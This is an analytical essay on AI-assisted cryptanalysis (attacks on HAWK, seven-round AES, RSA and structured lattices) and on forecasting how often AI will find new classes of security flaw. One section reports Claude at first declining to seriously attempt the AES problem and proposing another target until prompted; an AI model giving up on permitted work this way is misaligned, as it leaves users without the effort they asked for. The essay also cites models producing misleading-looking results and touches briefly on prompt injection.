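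Researchers already had good reason to look for symmetries in HAWK. In 2024, a team found one that broke HAWK's original security assumption, and the designers had to amend the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles then worked out what an attacker could do with another symmetry. Mythos Preview began with an extensive review of this literature, so the idea of looking for symmetries was available to it. Earlier human work had thus left it a much shorter answer to find.

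The remaining step was still difficult. In its report on the previous round, NIST wrote that existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. Straznickas and Weis say they know of no earlier attack on this kind of problem that used any reflection except complex conjugation.

Human experts were also getting closer. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted to a preprint server two days after Anthropic's announcement, reduces the problem for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary had probably done much of the work before the announcement. Their result is weaker than Anthropic's, but it suggests that specialists might soon have found the full attack.

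The person directing Mythos Preview had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic says this person mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Straznickas and Weis describe most of the mathematical discoveries as "AI-assisted" and say they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. They also thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier research properly, which they say is harder when AI has assisted.

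The agents nearly missed the attack. One considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after discussion. A single agent might have found the right idea and abandoned it, as Fogh did when his experiment on Meltdown gave a negative result.

Commentators disagree about how original the attack is. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and instead extends well-known tools that were already available. He finds this worrying because AI excels at this sort of work. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, calls the attack "genuinely new mathematics, found by a machine". Green's description fits the paper better, since the methods for searching the smaller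 lattice and recovering the key come from earlier work, although the construction of that lattice seems to be new.

The attack counts as a new technique. The symmetry is a known kind of weakness, and the method for finding it should apply to HAWK-like schemes built on many other number systems. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), it exploits the extra algebraic structure in HAWK, and the general lattice problem behind the scheme remains open. HAWK's designers have withdrawn it from the competition. Doubling the key size would restore its security, but small, fast keys were the main reason to choose HAWK.

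### The Möbius Bridge

The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. It scrambles each block of data in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. Nobody can break all ten, so cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is.

Some of the best attacks on seven rounds are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker calculates a large table of intermediate results in advance, then works from real encrypted messages towards the same intermediate point and looks for a match. In the earlier attack that Mythos Preview improved, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look each one up in the table. The model devised a new kind of fingerprint for the table's entries, called a Möbius Bridge. This fingerprint is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker no longer has to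 guess.

The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, which would have cancelled some of the gain, but the model found other ways to reduce the computation. Anthropic estimates an overall speedup of 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures the running time.

The attack is far from practical. It needs about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted with the same key. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take about a million billion years. Green puts the remaining work at 2^89 cipher operations. The best seven-round attack listed in CryptanalysisBench takes 2^99 steps but needs only 2^97 messages, so the new attack saves computation partly because it builds on a method that needs more data.

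Green calls it "a small increment in our knowledge", though an interesting one for its methods. The Möbius Bridge is at most a new technique, because it makes one step more efficient in a type of attack that people have been refining for years. If it helps only against seven-round AES, even calling it a new technique overstates its significance.

### Getting the model to try

At first Claude didn't seriously attempt the AES problem. In early runs it reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and suggested choosing another target. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its own agents' instructions to tell them to look for novel ideas, and made some progress on six-round AES.

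The researcher next asked why Claude wasn't attempting seven. Over the following three days, the only substantive help was three more messages, which told Claude to stop looking for easy attacks, stick with AES, and aim for something worth publishing. None contained any cryptography. Claude came up with the Möbius Bridge about three days after the last message and the refined attack a few days later, by which time it had written about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

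These messages gave the model much less help than the rumour that may have reached OpenAI's team in the Navier–Stokes case, because the researcher didn't know which approach would work, or whether any would. So it is reasonable to credit the idea to the model. Anthropic also published the reasoning in which the idea first appears, after the model had proposed and rejected several others.

The early refusals show that negative results can mislead. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded that Claude couldn't improve on the published attacks. Its pessimism was sensible, since AES is probably the most heavily studied cipher in existence and most experts would have predicted the same failure. But in an open-ended search, a model's belief about what is possible works like an evaluator that rejects ideas before anyone has tried them.

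### Checking takes longer than finding

Claude took about a week to find the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They spent several hundred hours learning enough to check it and write the paper. At that rate, a system that produced one such result every week would need about eight people just to check its results.

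The attack on HAWK was much easier to check because it can be run in full on the smallest version. An attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, can also be run in full. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. When Anthropic announced this in July, it was still working out exactly when the attack succeeds, but it could already choose a random key and confirm that the program recovered it.

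Green considers verification the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but even better at producing "results that look real but are misleading". A proof in Lean can help, but an expert still has to make sure that Lean checked the statement that matters.

People make similar mistakes. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (June 2026), Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described an attack that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's if four unproved assumptions had held. Within a week, after discussions with other experts, they acknowledged that one of the assumptions didn't support their claim about the attack's speed. HAWK's specialists could resolve this quickly because they had only one paper to examine, and they might have struggled if there had been fifty.

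A lab will tend to announce attacks it can check in hours rather than those that take months, so the published record on ciphers is probably biased towards attacks that are easy to check, as the record on software flaws is.

### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

RSA is an older public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two secret prime numbers whose product forms the public key. In a 1024-bit key, that product has about 309 digits. Most systems now use 2048 bits or more, but some old ones still use the shorter keys.

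In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents worked with cryptographers to reduce the resources needed to forge signatures and found a way to factor keys with fewer resources. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure against both attacks.

People have known since the 1970s that factoring the public key breaks RSA, and they have long expected 1024-bit keys to become affordable to attack. The two announced methods make known kinds of attack cheaper, so they are at most new techniques for those attacks. It is less clear whether the ideas came from the agents or the experts. Experts who "work with" agents might only check the output, or they might supply the plan, so these results are weaker evidence of machine originality than the AES attack, for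 which Anthropic published the prompts.

In September, AI coding agents also helped to factor an 862-bit RSA challenge number and, 16 days later, an 896-bit one. Neither result involved a new idea. Birch explains that the agents rewrote an existing algorithm to run on a large group of graphics processors. Code-breaking records can therefore reflect good programming alone.

### A new attack on structured lattices

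By late November, rumours were circulating that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing such claims. Reuters also reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

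On 30 November, Anthropic announced several papers produced with unreleased Claude models. The papers are about lattices, not RSA. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum schemes that NIST has standardised. ML-KEM is widely used, including in most web browsers.

Both schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the schemes fast. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks had treated structured lattices like any others. The new algorithm uses the patterns, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly as the patterned parts get larger.

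As a simplified comparison, suppose one attack takes 2^*n* steps and another takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256 for the first attack, but by only 2^17, or about 131,000, for the second. The real formula has much larger exponents, so the advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in use.

At the sizes in use, the new algorithm is much slower than existing attacks, which are themselves infeasible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the algorithm's scale "galactic". Breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, formed just before the announcement, and some of its members had received drafts on 16 November. It advises people to keep moving to the new standards,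 though it expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

Some of the other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker fewer patterns to use. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack that runs on an ordinary computer against any mainstream lattice scheme. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says the company nevertheless has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards.

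Ryan describes the algorithm as "a new line of attack" that researchers will need to explore, which makes it the strongest candidate for a new framing among the published results on ciphers. But it is better described as a major new technique, because it confirms an old suspicion that a lattice's structure might be a weakness. That suspicion is one reason some cryptographers preferred unstructured lattices, and an attack on HAWK's structure had broken the scheme four months earlier. We don't know how Anthropic's researchers and the models divided the work.

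### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat.

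Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

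None of these statements names the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, was affected. His warning fits the official advice, because post-quantum schemes are meant to replace these systems, but it doesn't confirm the rumour that somebody can break a 2048-bit RSA key today.

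Outsiders can't classify these weaknesses yet because they don't know what the ideas are, how much of the work the models did, or whether the two companies found the same thing. If the companies did, any similarly capable model could probably have found it too, much as several teams discovered Meltdown within months of one another.

The importance of such a result may depend little on where it falls on the scale from instance to framing. If a model found a fast way to factor large numbers, the method would be a new technique rather than a new framing, because everyone already knows that factoring breaks RSA. Yet it would expose systems that experts had studied for half a century and thought secure.

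## Forecasting new kinds of attack

Defenders can partly prepare for a new way to break RSA because they know which systems use RSA. They have much less information to help them prepare for an attack based on an idea nobody has had yet. Even a rough forecast of how often such ideas will appear would help them decide how much to spend on preparing.

### Four numbers to multiply

The number of new framings we should expect machine searches to produce in a year is

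N × s × e × r

where

- N is the number of candidates the searches test, each one a specific guess about how some system might fail;
- s is the share of those candidates that carry an idea nobody has stated;
- e is the chance that the evaluator registers such a candidate;
- r is the chance that a person or a machine then recognises the general idea.

Suppose searches test a million candidates a year and one in 100,000 contains an unstated idea. If the evaluator registers a tenth of those ideas, and someone recognises a fifth of the ones it registers, the searches produce 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 new framings a year, or one every five years.

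All these figures are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain. If s, e and r could each be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54 (10^√3). The forecast would then range from one new framing every 270 years to eleven a year.

The formula is more useful for comparing changes. Making the evaluator ten times as likely to register a new idea helps as much as testing ten times as many candidates. If e is close to zero, as it was when crash detectors were used on SQL injection, more computing power achieves almost nothing. The factors also affect one another. Giving the same number of readers ten times as many reports could lower r by as much as it raises N.

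### Which of the four AI has raised

AI has raised the number of candidates tested. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. It took him six hours with two free AI models.

AI has probably also increased the number of candidates that contain an unstated idea, such as shared-parser confusion. It is less clear whether their share of all candidates has risen, because most of the extra candidates are guesses about known kinds of flaw.

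There is much less evidence about the evaluator. Some tools, such as Revizor, test more broadly, but many still look for weaknesses their builders already know about. MITRE's *CWE-1420*, the catalogue entry for leaks like Spectre, rates tools that check a processor for known weaknesses as highly effective, but warns that they "may not be useful for detecting unknown weaknesses".

Models don't yet seem good at deciding what to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test for security flaws is a different task, but it also requires judgement about what is worth measuring.

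In another METR task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some evidence that recognising a good idea is still hard for them. However, Claude recognised that its result on the zeta function was worth publishing. That is one success in mathematics, on a question that was already famous, so it is weak evidence about r in security.

### What 500 findings without a new framing would show

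Suppose someone reads 500 flaws found by AI, looks for new framings and finds none. If each flaw independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500. The highest value of p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate after n independent trials without a success. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 10,000 findings a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 new framings a year. Someone would have to read 30,000 independent findings without seeing a new framing to lower the upper limit to one a year.

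The limit only describes what the 500 findings fail to rule out, so nobody should forecast 60. The findings should also do little to change some forecasters' minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI never finds new framings and that one in 10,000 of its findings contains one. If the second view is right, 500 findings still have a 95% chance of containing none. Seeing none in these 500 should therefore raise the forecaster's confidence in "never" from 50% to only about 51%.

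Real findings aren't independent either. Agents that share a model, a prompt and a codebase tend to produce similar findings. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of findings in each batch and ρ is the correlation between findings in the same batch. If the 500 findings came in 25 batches of 20, with ρ at 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The upper limit would then rise to about 6%, or some 600 a year.

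Searchers can reduce this problem by starting each agent in a different place. Thomas Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes how the security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same prompt repeatedly, each time starting from a different source file. Changing the file sends each run along a different path through the code and stops the runs from settling on the same dull answers. Kettle's fragments of standards documents served much the same purpose.

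The evidence is weaker still because people chose what to search for. If 450 of the 500 findings came from searches for memory errors, only the other 50 had much chance of containing anything else, and the upper limit is again 3/50, or 6%. Readers may also miss new ideas. If a reader would notice only one new framing in five, the true rate could be five times the limit calculated from what they noticed.

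If next year's agents use the same prompts to search for the same memory errors, last year's empty record is good evidence that they won't find a new framing either, but it is of little use for predicting what a search with a broader test would find.

### How often people find new framings

A forecaster would like to compare AI with people at finding new kinds of attack, but nobody seems to keep a count of new attack classes, although two public lists come close.

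The first is a yearly list of the ten best web hacking techniques. According to PortSwigger's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques*, it began in 2006, stopped after the 2015 edition, and resumed in 2017 under PortSwigger. There are always ten winners, so counting them doesn't show whether a year was good. The number of nominations varies, but for reasons other than how many new techniques were found. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, Kettle reports 63 nominations, down from 121 the year before, and suggests that AI may have distracted people. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*, Kettle had cut those 121 to 103 by removing work that was out of scope, from the wrong year, or not innovative.

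None of the ten winners for 2025 is clearly a new framing, even though an expert panel chose them for originality from a whole year's research. Vladislav Korchagin won first place for adapting old SQL injection methods to attack the templates that websites use to build pages. Alex Brown came second for turning an attack on particular programming frameworks into a general method. Both are strong new techniques. Ninth place went to work on a feature of HTTP/2, which Kettle presents as an example of old flaws reappearing in a new protocol.

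With only ten entries, however, the true share could be as high as 26%. Classifying the 190 or so winners from all 19 editions could give a better estimate. The list would still cover only the web, so it would miss Rowhammer and Spectre. Kettle also leaves PortSwigger's own work out of the final ten, which removes some of the field's most original research.

The second list is MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, known as CWE. It grew from 808 weaknesses in September 2019 (MITRE, 2019) to 956 in October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), a net gain of about 21 a year. But much of the growth comes from covering more subjects. MITRE reported that 20 of the 26 additions in version 4.3 concerned hardware. One of three additions listed in MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) is "Reliance on HTTP instead of HTTPS", a mistake that people had understood for decades.

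The dates are unreliable too, as the six-year wait for a Spectre entry showed. Rowhammer can also be hard to find in the records. INCIBE's *CVE-2015-0565* (2020), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Google's Native Client software that made Rowhammer attacks possible. The record appeared in 2020 and classifies the flaw under "Buffer Errors".

One of the better candidates for a new framing in the catalogue is an entry that MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) announced. It covers programs that build a language model's prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. This flaw opened up a large new area of attack, but a strict judge would reject it as a new framing because it is the same confusion of data and commands as in SQL injection.

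The best-known attacks give a lower rate than either list. SQL injection, request smuggling, Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre are five framings since 1998, or about one every five or six years. This must be an undercount, since it includes only ideas that became famous. A plausible human rate is therefore between one every five years and a few a year, depending on how strictly we define a framing.

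Lbath and colleagues' count for 2025 works out at about 48,000 CVE records over the full year. If people find one new framing a year, that is one for every 48,000 records. A machine exactly as inventive as people would then have a 95% chance of finding none among the 2,290 flaws credited to AI in 2026. If people find one every five years, the chance is 99%.

Counts of flaws also rise after a framing appears. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* reports that the US vulnerability database listed one flaw with a hardware category in 2010, two in 2015, 115 in 2020 and 566 in 2025. Better labelling explains part of the increase, but Spectre and Meltdown also gave people a reason to look for hardware flaws. A forecaster who saw only two flaws listed in 2015 could easily have concluded that hardware was safe.

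### Which past to use

The forecast also depends on what we compare current AI with.

Someone who bases a forecast on the hand-coded programs will expect very few new framings. The record of these programs covers about 60 years, which is long enough to see how the early excitement turned out. AM ran out of good concepts, and Bacon needed people to pick its variables. The comparison still works well for fuzzers and for agents that accept only crashes, but it works badly for a language model's ability to propose ideas, because the model doesn't start with 115 concepts, as AM did, or three rules about ratios, as Bacon did.

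Recent AI mathematics suggests the opposite. The same kind of models that search for flaws have solved problems on which experts had worked for decades, and a forecaster in 2023 who relied on the record of AM would have been badly wrong about 2026. But mathematicians had already stated those problems, and Lean could check any proof. Nobody can ask an agent to prove a theorem about a kind of flaw that no one has imagined. Attacks on ciphers are a closer comparison, because they are real attacks and cryptographers define success broadly. The AI results published in that field so far include new techniques but no clear new framing.

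The third option is to extend a trend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 and reached a record 174 in November 2026.

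Trends like these have predicted progress fairly well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had since changed the tasks.

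Suppose finding a new framing takes an expert a year of work, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the current horizon, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon in about 22 months, in September 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030.

Critics have found several problems with the measurements behind such a calculation:

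- METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and had estimated the rest.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.
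- Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so we can't tell from a chart whether one improvement was bigger than another.

If the growth continues, these errors delay the forecast date by less than their size suggests. A horizon that is 2.3 times too long delays the date by about four months, and one that is 33 times too long delays it by 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, which would delay the date further.

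The weakness in the calculation is its assumption that finding a new framing is just a long task. METR can measure a horizon only on tasks with a defined measure of success. Fogh did his speculative execution experiment in his spare time, but the field had taken years to notice that it was worth doing, and more hours of work on existing problems might not have helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

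A forecaster can use different precedents for different questions. The trends are a good guide to N and to how quickly models will learn to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mathematics and ciphers are the best guide to how well a model will find an idea once somebody has posed the question. The old programs remain the right comparison for a search with a narrow evaluator, however capable the model is.

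### Would AI have found Rowhammer or Spectre?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has proposed the more direct approach of analysing how hard it would have been for AI systems to discover and use historical hardware flaws, such as Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown, if people hadn't found them first. He doesn't think the analysis would be easy, but he can imagine a serious attempt giving an obvious answer either way.

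The main objection is contamination, since every current model was trained on text about these flaws. Using a model trained on older text doesn't solve this, because the famous flaws predate capable language models. Testers could use obscure flaws instead, but those may also be in the training data.

A second objection is that finding such flaws requires reasoning from first principles, and nobody would find them just by generating a lot of data from a processor and looking for patterns. The results of Phantom Trails are evidence against the strong form of this claim, but they are not evidence that anyone would have understood them before 2018.

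It is also important to test whether agents can find a new kind of attack, which is harder than finding an example of a known kind. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues gave agents seven deliberately weak defences and asked them to find memory accesses that would flip bits or stall the memory controller. The agents knew how a defence worked in only some of the tests. The results matter to chip makers who keep their defences secret, but they do not show whether agents can find a new kind of attack, because the researchers told them what kind to look for.

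A version that avoids contamination could use invented computers:

1. A small team designs 20 simulated machines, each with a manual. In ten of them, two features that work exactly as documented combine to expose one user's data to another. The other ten have no planted flaw, so the testers can measure false alarms.
2. Outside specialists read descriptions of the planted flaws. The team replaces any flaw that they recognise as a known kind.
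3. The team keeps everything offline and uses each machine only once, so that no later model can learn the answers.
4. Agents get the manual, the simulator and a fixed budget. Some have to report anything that seems wrong. Others also get a general test for whether one user's secrets affect what another user can observe.
5. Human experts attempt the same machines with the same instructions.

The team could see from the logs where each failure occurred. An agent might never produce a triggering input, might produce one that its test did not flag, or might dismiss the alarm. To find out whether an agent had understood the general idea and not just a single instance, the team could give its report to someone testing a different machine with the same kind of flaw and see whether the report helped that person find it.

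Ten flawed machines would be enough to detect a strong ability but not a weak one. An agent that finds one such flaw in five would miss all ten about 11% of the time, while an agent that finds one in 20 would miss them all about 60% of the time.

This experiment has two other weaknesses. A person has to think of each flaw before planting it, so the flaws may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of. The simulator also contains only what its builders put in, so it would lack charge leakage of the kind Rowhammer exploits unless they added some undocumented physics. Testers could check the results using real flaws that have been reported privately but not yet disclosed to the public. Google told Intel about Spectre seven months before the public heard, which would have been plenty of time for such a test. But a researcher might wait years for a suitable case.

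### Signs that should change a forecast

Some events would be good reasons to expect more new framings from AI:

- Other researchers find flaws in many unrelated products by following an idea that a model stated, and build tools to look for more.
- A system like Kettle's notices an odd result, writes its own new check and reaches an important discovery without a person choosing the steps.
- A language model finds an unknown kind of leak in a processor. Arteris pointed out in 2026 that the models' published finds stopped at the boundary between software and hardware, and suggested that this was partly because they had far fewer chip designs to learn from.
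- METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful.

A headline about a "new attack" is weaker evidence. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack*, reported that the attack could fill more than 30 gigabytes of a server's memory within seconds and affected several major web servers. The technique was serious, and more attacks like it would show that models are getting better at combining known ideas. An AI credit in MITRE's catalogue also needs checking. AI helped draft an entry on mismatches between a chip's simulation and the finished design, but a working group of experts had identified the gap.

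The forecast should fall if agents with broad tests search many kinds of system for several years and report only familiar flaws. It should also fall if readers review tens of thousands of varied findings without seeing a new idea, or if models keep improving on checkable tasks while their judgement hardly changes. A drop in the number of ordinary flaws found would be weak evidence either way, since people might just have fixed most of them.

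### What defenders would do differently

| Forecast for new framings | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| One every five years or fewer | Spend most of the money on fixing known kinds of flaw faster and removing whole kinds, for example by replacing code that is prone to memory errors |
| About one a year | Also keep an inventory of chips and software, and a trained team that can respond to a flaw nobody has a procedure for |
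| Several a year, some of them secret | Also keep the most sensitive work on separate machines, and design systems so that one broken assumption doesn't expose everything |

Hardware makers have the most reason to prepare early, because they can't always repair a chip after selling it. Arteris recommends that they keep models of old chips, so engineers can replay a new attack and check a fix, and learn to respond in weeks instead of quarters. Arteris sells tools for checking chip designs, so it benefits from this advice, but the advice is sensible even if new kinds of attack seem fairly unlikely.

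How likely an attack must be to justify preparing for it depends on the costs. Suppose a company would lose $30 million from an unfamiliar kind of attack, preparation would cut the loss to $10 million, and preparing costs $1 million a year. Preparation pays for itself if the company expects to face such an attack more than once every 20 years. This is true whether people or AI think of the attack first, and people alone may already come up with such attacks more often than that. A higher forecast for AI would mainly affect more expensive measures, such as separate machines, which the company might otherwise put off.
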